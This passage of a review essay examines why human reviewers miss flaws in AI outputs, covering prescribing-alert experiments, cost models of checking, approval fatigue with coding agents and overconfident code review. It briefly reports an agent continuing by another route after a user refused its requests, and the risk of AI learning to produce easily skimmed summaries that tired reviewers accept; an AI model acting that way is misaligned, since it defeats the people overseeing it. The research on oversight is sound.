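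Unlike the overload view, this view implies that trying harder would help, because reviewers have capacity they aren't using. It also predicts that people will miss a larger share of flaws as a system becomes more reliable, because they will check less when checks rarely find anything. The code-review experiment by Baum and colleagues provides some support, since finding bugs was more strongly associated with review time than with working memory. But the reviewers chose how long to spend, and the more motivated ones may also have been more skilled.

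Human factors researchers have two overlapping terms for the problem: complacency, which is about where people look, and automation bias, which is about how they reach a decision. The two often occur together, but a reviewer can also look at the evidence and still accept the machine's answer.

### The prescribing experiment

Three papers draw on one experiment that recorded what people missed and what they had checked. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the participants' errors, a 2018 paper reports their cognitive load, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyses their checking.

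The participants were 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. They used a simulated prescribing system to order the medicines listed for a series of fictional patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out. The system had a built-in drug reference where they could look up any medicine and find the information they needed to recognise the danger.

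Each student worked through some cases with no computer alerts, some with correct alerts and some with wrong ones. A correct alert warned about the dangerous medicine. A wrong alert warned about a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. The researchers also varied complexity. A simple case had three medicines and six pieces of information that might affect one another, while a complex case had eight medicines and 17 pieces.

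| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine: simple cases** | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine: complex cases** | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| **Left out a safe medicine: simple cases** | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| **Left out a safe medicine: complex cases** | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most omission errors. Wrong alerts raised omission errors by about 30 percentage points compared with no alerts, and roughly two-thirds of students followed the wrong alerts. Neither complexity nor interrupting students mid-case to calculate a dose had a significant effect on either kind of error.

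These results are hard to explain on the overload view. The students found the complex cases more demanding, yet they missed the dangerous medicine about as often in the simple ones. A defender could reply that even the simple cases were hard enough to make students miss it. Lyell and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that both the simple and the complex cases were already past the point at which complexity becomes a risk.

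In the 2018 paper, the researchers tested whether high cognitive load caused the bias. They found instead that students who missed the dangerous medicine had significantly lower load than those who caught it. This fits the idea that they were not trying hard enough, although spotting a danger also gives a student more to think about. Students who obeyed a false alert showed no such difference. If they obeyed to avoid work, their load should have been lower too.

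### What the students checked

The system logged every visit to the drug reference. The totals below combine simple and complex cases and leave out the interrupted ones.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened the page on the dangerous medicine** | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| **Missed the danger after opening it** | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| **Missed the danger without opening it** | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

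Students were much less likely to open the page they needed when the system had warned them about something else. Those who didn't open it missed the danger more often, as the view predicts.

But reduced checking explains only part of the harm. The overall miss rate was 47% in cases with no alerts and 77% in cases with wrong alerts. If students with wrong alerts had opened the right page as often as students without alerts did, and the miss rates in the last column had stayed the same, they would still have missed the danger about 65% of the time. By this calculation, opening the page less often accounts for about 12 of the 30 percentage points, or about seven using the miss rates from the no-alert column instead. The split is rough because the students chose when to look something up, and those who did may already have been suspicious.

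The time students spent reading is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Those who missed the danger spent 24.7% of their task time on drug references, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. These figures cover only the 366 cases in which a student opened at least one reference and the system recorded the times properly. The median simple case took two minutes and 45 seconds and the median complex one took five minutes and 25 seconds, so the gap is about six seconds in a simple case and 12 in a complex one. The reading time also includes every page a student opened, not only the one that mattered.

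Complexity reduced the share of time students spent checking from 33.6% to 19.5%, partly because they had five more prescriptions to enter. Multiplying these shares by the median times gives about 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 in a complex one. Although the students spent nearly the same time reading about eight medicines as about three, they made no more errors, which *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* calls puzzling.

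### Students who looked and still missed the danger

The strongest evidence against this view comes from students who checked and still made errors. When the alerts were wrong, 17 of the 37 students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine. With no alerts, 40 of 113 did the same, so reliance on alerts cannot explain their errors. Students who consulted the page that contradicted a false alert still followed the alert 45.9% of the time.

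Lyell and colleagues connect this to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people fail to notice something in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. On this reading, the students opened the page but put too little thought into it, which would fit their lower cognitive load. That may be right, but it stretches the view, just as "giving up" stretches the overload view. If opening the evidence and missing the flaw still counts as checking too little, the view can explain any miss. Some students may have read the page carefully but lacked the knowledge to connect a warning on it with something in the patient's history.

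The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to double-check every one. Few did so when an alert was wrong. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* notes that automation bias has resisted most attempts to reduce it, including prompts to verify. If laziness were the whole explanation, we would expect reminders to work better.

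The students also had some excuse. The alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them, so "highly accurate" was misleading. Each of those cases was also designed to trigger one warning about one medicine, so a student who had dealt with the warning could reasonably think the problem was solved. Something similar happens in code review when an AI checker flags a harmless line but fails to flag the double discount, and the reviewer deals with that line and misses the discount too. The experiment is less informative about reviewing a long AI-written report, which has no alerts, and about experienced professionals, who would know many of the dangers without looking them up.

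### When a check is worth its cost

A reminder to check does not make checking any cheaper or more likely to find something. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats the decision as arithmetic. Suppose an AI drafts a brief containing nine figures from company accounts, and looking up each figure takes three minutes. A full check takes 27 minutes. If a wrong figure that escapes costs 600 minutes to put right later, checking pays when

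error rate × 600 > 27,

which means an error rate above 27/600, or 4.5%. Someone who believes that 3% of briefs contain an error does better, on average, by not checking at all.

Lijo also models reviewers who can check for as long as they like. The chance of finding a flaw that is there rises quickly at first and then levels off:

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)

Here *V* is the number of minutes spent checking and *κ* is the average time it takes to find a flaw. If a share *q* of outputs are flawed, repairing a flaw found in review costs *R* minutes, and an escaped flaw costs *c* minutes, the reviewer should keep going until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected cost. That gives

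best *V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

When the error rate is below *q*†, the reviewer should not check. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

Above that threshold, flaws escape at the same rate however good the AI is, because a sensible reviewer uses any improvement in the AI to save time. Making outputs easier to check does leave fewer flaws in the finished work, since a lower *κ* lowers *q*†.

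The formula applies only if the person deciding how much to check counts all the time lost to an escaped flaw, but often someone else loses most of that time. If the reviewer of the nine-figure brief loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, and counts only those, the break-even error rate for a full check rises from 4.5% to 45%. That reviewer would approve nearly everything unread, even if they were clear-headed, rested and right about the AI.

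Reviewers also have to know the error rate, and they lose evidence about it when they skip checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of briefs contain an error, an organisation would need to audit about 67 briefs and find no errors. For the 0.85% threshold, Lijo puts the number at 352.

### Reviewers told the wrong error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on briefs of this kind, using AI reviewers rather than human ones. Each reviewer was a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a tool for looking up figures and a prompt that stated the costs of a check and of a missed error.

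When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewers' checking closely matched what that rate justified. At 2%, three-quarters checked nothing. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing were almost equally worthwhile, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. They hardly ever checked only part of a brief, although a single look-up caught about a third of the planted errors.

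Lijo then misled the reviewers in 40 reviews by giving the error rate in the prompt as 3% when it was 30%. Of these reviewers, 29 made no look-ups. A wrong figure got through in nine of the 40 briefs, but in none when reviewers of the same drafts knew the true rate. By the times given in the prompt, trusting the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of trouble later. Telling reviewers to treat the 3% figure as unverified helped little. Of the 40 who received that instruction, 26 remarked that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

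Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing an error corrected it, so all of these misses came from checking too little. Many of the medical students, by contrast, found the right page and still erred. The experiment therefore shows how misplaced trust could cause misses in a reviewer that weighs costs as instructed and reads whatever it opens, but not that people behave this way. An AI reviewer that follows the costs in its prompt is also partly just following instructions.

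### Why people miss rare flaws more often

The same arithmetic helps to explain the low-prevalence effect, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rarely there. One reason is that they stop looking sooner. If nearly every search ends with nothing found, people learn to allow less time for it. Lijo's formula produces this pattern even for a perfectly calibrated reviewer:

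| Outputs with a flaw | Best checking time | Share of flaws missed | Flaws that escape per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

Reviewers would let through no more flaws than before and spend much less time on review, but an organisation that tracked only the share of flaws caught would conclude that they were getting steadily worse.

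People also become slower to object. In the terms of signal detection theory, their criterion rises. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion at

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*,

where *p* is the share of outputs with a flaw and *c* now stands for the criterion. Take Ana from the earlier example, whose *d′* is 1.53. If half of all outputs are flawed, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 78% of the flaws. If 5% are flawed, it rises to 1.92 and she catches 12%. In a queue of 1,000 changes with 50 flawed ones, she would stop about six flaws and send back about three good changes. She would be just as able to tell good code from bad as before.

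The two mistakes are usually not equally bad. If a missed flaw does 19 times as much harm as a needless objection, Ana's best criterion in the 5% queue goes back to 0. She would then catch 39 of the 50 flaws and send back 211 good changes. Her colleagues would probably complain about the needless objections before anyone noticed the benefit of catching more flaws, so everyday feedback pushes reviewers towards approving.

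### Approving requests by habit

Coding agents ask people for permission many times a day, for example before running a command or opening a file, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. After enough of them, users can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show that they check too little, since most requests deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to judge.

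Anthropic also tested this directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Overload in Sweller's sense is unlikely to explain the misses, because a single dangerous command has few interacting elements compared with a change spread over several files. The result probably overstates how careless people are in their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not hurt anything they cared about, so they had little reason to check carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for the automated check, which it was about to turn on by default.

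Developers report similar habits in their ordinary work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people do not seem to have one general level of diligence, and someone who inspects code closely may still approve a command that deletes a database without close review.

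Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and become less careful.

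People who check too little may still be under a high mental load. In the same survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding mentally. Somebody can approve a command without reading it because all their attention is on the code. Their overall load would then be high, even though they put almost no effort into checking the command.

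Many approval requests also give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user could not tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Reading the request more carefully would not reveal the danger, so some approvals that look careless are due to a lack of evidence.

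Refusing a request can seem equally pointless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, only for the agent to carry on another way. The user could then no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The paper concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, and that tools should not treat them as a sign of growing trust.

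Some users who approve more actions are supervising in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. That could be a sensible use of attention if the user notices trouble in time, but it would not help with a command that does its damage in a second.

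### Long watches

Detection also declines over time, even when the task stays the same, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They began to miss more of these longer jumps within the first half-hour.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think people get bored because nothing happens, so their attention drifts and they stop using capacity they still have. Others think people get exhausted, because watching for something rare is hard work that uses up their mental resources faster than they recover them. Boredom fits the view that reviewers check too little. Exhaustion is closer to overload, except that the strain builds up over an hour instead of coming from one difficult item. A break might help in either case, but making the work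 more demanding could relieve boredom and would make exhaustion worse.

In Anthropic's test, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but it has other possible explanations. After 50 harmless requests, a person has also learned to expect harmless ones. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests when theirs appeared may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

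Mackworth's task is even less like reviewing a report or a code change, because a reviewer can usually stop, reread or come back the next day, whereas his watchers could not pause the clock.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Changes over months are easier to study in code review, because software platforms keep the records. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in public projects during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth to the last, comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

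General leniency does not seem to explain the rise in approvals of the agents' work, because approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which people inspect less after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

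That argument is doubtful for two reasons. Reviewers write comments mainly to object, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read every line. And on Lijo's account, a reviewer with good reason to think the agents had improved ought to inspect less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality and that the agents received updates during the period. The median wait for a review in their records also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This could reflect a backlog, which would make time pressure a possible cause again.

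Researchers would need to know how many flaws there were to find to tell habituation from justified trust. They knew this in the prescribing experiment and in Anthropic's test, and in both, people missed most of the dangers when the machine gave them no correct warning. Yu and colleagues studied real reviewers over a longer period, but could count only the reviewers' actions.

### Losing the ability to check

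Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is self-reinforcing because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. Similarly, a developer who mostly approves an agent's code will write less code and may gradually lose the skill needed to spot the agent's mistakes.

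They also describe how hasty approval could affect the AI. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, it could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look further.

This position paper's evidence for these long-term effects is mostly indirect. It cites studies of people who used AI to write essays or to help with their work, and self-reports from developers who find supervision dull. None of this evidence measures whether the same reviewers catch fewer planted flaws after a year than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues also blame overload, bias and fatigue together, so their argument does not favour one explanation of missed flaws over another.

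They propose ways to make people think before they approve, such as having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should work if reviewers have the skill to find flaws but aren't using it. It would help less if they have lost the skill or never had it, because they could study the output for an hour and still not recognise the flaw.

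## The view that reviewers check but lack the knowledge or evidence to see the flaw

Some reviewers check carefully, with attention to spare, and still miss the flaw. They may not know the fact that would expose it, or they may run a test that flawed and sound outputs would both pass. They may also find the right evidence and misread it, as some of the medical students perhaps did after opening the right page of the drug reference. More effort or a lighter load would not help these reviewers much, since their knowledge and evidence would stay the same.

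On this view, a check helps only if a sound output would have given a different result. A reviewer who tested the shop's double-discount code on orders of one to nine items would see the right price every time, however many tests they ran. Testing one order of ten would reveal the incorrect $81 charge. The view also predicts that reviewers' confidence will be a poor guide to whether they have missed a flaw, because people who don't know what they have overlooked have no reason to feel unsure.

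### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what 36 people did while a coding agent wrote short Python functions for them. Each person had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem, and in the remaining two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The code had to pass the check before participants could hand it in, and the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the task brief or question the agent.

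They caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), with large differences between tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
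| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |

Confidence was about 4 out of 5 on every task, whether most participants caught the defect or almost nobody did. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect got through, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

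Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and fix it. Most participants did well on perceived and behavioural oversight, since they went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases.

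### Where the checks went wrong

The logs show that in six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the required check alone. In 23, they checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect. In another five, their test exposed the defect but they did not realise what the result meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

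The six cases with no extra check fit the view that people check too little, and the ten with an irrelevant or misread test fit the view that they lack knowledge or evidence. The largest group, in which reviewers reran the supplied example, could fit either view, since a reviewer may do this out of laziness or because they can't think of a better test.

The time participants spent on each task is weak evidence that they missed defects out of laziness. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes repairing the code and testing the repair, which people who missed the defect never had to do. Time also doesn't explain the differences between tasks. Participants spent the least time on Billing but caught its defect most often. Only one participant caught the defect in Conflicts, which took longer than every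 task except Tags.

Halfway through the experiment, after three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51%, although people were no more likely than before to go beyond the required check. They did get better at understanding what they saw, recognising the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 before the feedback. More of their checks also addressed the requirements, though that increase was not statistically significant. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant said that failing a task had made them think there might be "a trap in the questions".

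Other results also suggest that suspicion affects whether reviewers catch flaws. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If lack of knowledge were the only cause, the order of the tasks should not have mattered. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

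Participants had some idea of how hard they had checked but little idea of whether their checking had worked. They rated their own thoroughness higher on tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5) than on tasks where they missed it (3.49). Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not differ between caught and missed defects, and eye movements did not reliably distinguish them either.

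These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Professional reviewers know their own systems better, but they also work on much larger changes, where choosing the right test is harder.

### What developers accept as proof

Experienced developers describe similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who regularly use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or judged an agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand. Several knew that relying on tests was only as safe as the tests themselves. They did so to save effort, which may be sensible when the tests are good.

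Some developers recognised that they lacked the knowledge to spot flaws, which is a different problem from checking too little. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another said they usually have to trust the model when it uses a software library they have never used. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

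The interviews, conducted in mid-2025, cannot show how many flaws these habits let through. Kaufman and Murali (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgment was a simple choice between correct and incorrect, their hit rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate 26%, giving a *d′* of about 0.6, compared with 1.53 for Ana and Ben, the reviewers in the earlier example. Adding plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall.

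### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

If missed flaws came only from too little checking, paying people to check for longer should expose more of them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, or roughly 16 hours per person in total.

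Their final answers were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer without checking it. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less then. The same was true of a group who were paid a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right.

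Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An AI's wrong answer may contain many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them can feel that they have verified the whole answer.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, *klaku* in the first and *krixa* in the second. Participants could settle the question by looking up those two words, but confirming that the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I" wouldn't help them choose, because both options contained it.

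Probability theory makes the difference exact. After any finding,

new odds that the AI is right = old odds × P(finding if the AI is right) / P(finding if the AI is wrong).

An AI that is right 75% of the time starts with odds of 3 to 1 in its favor. A reviewer is equally likely to confirm a shared phrase whether the AI is right or wrong, so even an hour of confirming shared phrases should leave those odds unchanged. Suppose the reviewer instead checks a dictionary entry, which supports the AI's choice 90% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Finding support raises the probability that the AI is right to about 93%, while finding none lowers it to about 27%.

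Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In the funeral example, two of the six questions were about wording that both translations shared. Overall, the lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and in the first wave of the experiment they did significantly worse than people without them. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

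It is less certain that confirmation bias caused the errors. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, so reading GPT-4's answers first does not seem to have reduced accuracy overall. Participants may not have known enough law or surgery to recognise which of their findings mattered. Two of the ten people without AI outscored all 106 other participants, but two others in that group were among the worst performers.

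An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people can sometimes catch a model's errors without knowing the subject. In it, 192 people each answered four questions, which they could discuss with GPT-3.5. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, and the participants' final answers were right 71% of the time. The half who had first read AI-written arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. In about 40 conversations, participants rejected the model's wrong first answer and reached the right one by noticing contradictions in what it said or by piecing together information it gave them. This required no expertise, but it would work less well on a model that is consistent in its errors.

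### When people know what the model doesn't

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an AI model beat both unaided people and the model alone on two sets of difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see why. On the factual questions, people exchanged fewer messages with the model when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they didn't (5.6). The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment.

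The good results therefore do not seem to have come from long cross-examinations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants used the simpler strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and its user knows the answers to 15 of the other 40. The user can score 75 without judging any of the model's arguments. If a later model gets 95 right and the user knows the answer to one of the other five, the user adds only one point, for a score of 96.

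The reanalysis is indirect, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also did not appear in the second set, which tested reading comprehension. Still, the reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that results from weaker models will hold for stronger ones, because the people in those experiments may have been supplying facts that current models can already provide. In the 2026 version of the paper, the team cautions that its own disappointing results apply to the simple methods it tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

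### Teachers who could see the right mark

Reviewers sometimes miss flaws even when they have all the knowledge and evidence they need. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

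When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

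Neither overload nor missing knowledge explains these errors well. The teachers only had to count ticks, yet they were far off even when the mark they were shown had a colleague's name on it. They seem to have started from that mark and adjusted it too little. The AI label made the error somewhat worse in one direction but did not cause most of it.

It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh, and the researchers suggest that people take severity as a sign of competence. However, the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so those who had accepted the proposed mark might have rated its source highly to justify their decision, as the news site Silicon Canals points out.

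Expertise did not clearly make teachers more likely to challenge AI marks. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so those differences may not be real.

The experiment measured how willing people were to overrule a mark in a short online survey with nothing at stake, but other easy tasks give a similar result. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with the help of an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. The task was easy, since they made almost no errors on the other types, yet they often followed the AI where it was wrong. In a related experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026),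 82% of participants who got no warning about errors still reported noticing some. Those who accepted more of the wrong advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

### Experts who doubted the AI

Teaching experts were more sceptical in an experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve experts rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

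The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. In signal detection terms, these rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 and a criterion of about +0.7, so the experts missed errors partly because they were reluctant to object. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

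A lack of knowledge should not have caused many of these misses, because Dong and colleagues excluded errors that nobody could identify from the video alone. But the experts disagreed considerably with each other before they saw any AI scores, so some of the apparent misses may have been differences of opinion about, for example, whether a video's pacing deserved a 2 or a 4.

Experts rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI's score was right (17% of the time) or planted (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But when the score was planted, keeping their own rating was usually the right response. The experts had already rated the video themselves, so any who distrusted the AI's score had good reason to keep their own. The Greek teachers had no mark of their own to go back to when they saw the proposed 5. This fits Mitchell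 and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers should record a judgment before seeing the AI's, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to test it.

The clearest case of missing knowledge in the study was a mistake that nobody had planted. A biology video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division, but cells copy their DNA before division begins. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

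### Is missing knowledge a kind of overload?

A cognitive load theorist could accept all these findings and still object that missing knowledge is a form of overload, because a person without an expert's schemas must hold more elements in mind. The silent-defect experiment is consistent with this objection, since beginners caught 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and anyone who thinks knowledge matters, for whatever reason, would expect the same order.

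The objection holds when a reviewer has all the necessary information but cannot combine it. A novice who reads the shop's three files has everything needed to find the double discount. The novice could probably find it with a pencil, enough time and the relevant lines side by side. This suggests that working memory was the obstacle.

The meiosis video is different because raters who don't know when cells copy their DNA have very little to hold in mind, just a claim that sounds reasonable. Taking notes would not help them, and neither would twice the working memory. They need one more fact, and learning it would slightly increase the number of elements they have to consider. If this counts as overload, the term covers any error that a better-informed person would have avoided.

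The Conflicts result is also hard to explain by cognitive load. The defect was a single wrong sign, `<=` instead of `<`, so a reviewer had to consider only the end of one class, the start of the next, the sign and the rule for classes that touch. The Billing defect required considering about as much: a charge, a refund, the total and the rule that refunds reduce it. Yet participants caught the Billing defect nine times as often, probably because everyone knows what a refund should do to a bill, but few people think to test a class that starts exactly when another ends.

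Load theory becomes untestable if researchers infer the number of elements from who missed the flaw, because misses will then always go with high element counts, whatever the cause. A load theorist could explain the misses on Conflicts this way, by saying that it must have contained more elements for these participants than it seems to. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody can determine exactly what a reader already knows, so a theorist can always adjust the count afterwards.

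Researchers can avoid this by testing reviewers' knowledge and setting the count of facts needed to see each flaw before the review begins. Cognitive load theory predicts that reviewers who know every relevant fact will miss more flaws as the number of facts they have to combine rises. If these reviewers miss simple flaws as often as complex ones, something other than overload is causing misses.

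A second test could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the meiosis video to raters who have failed a question about when DNA is copied. One group would see the video as it is. Another would get a transcript with the relevant lines side by side, which reduces load without adding knowledge. A third would be told beforehand that cells copy their DNA before division, which adds knowledge and may slightly increase load. The transcript should help most if raters miss the flaw because of overload, and the fact should help most if they miss it because they lack knowledge.

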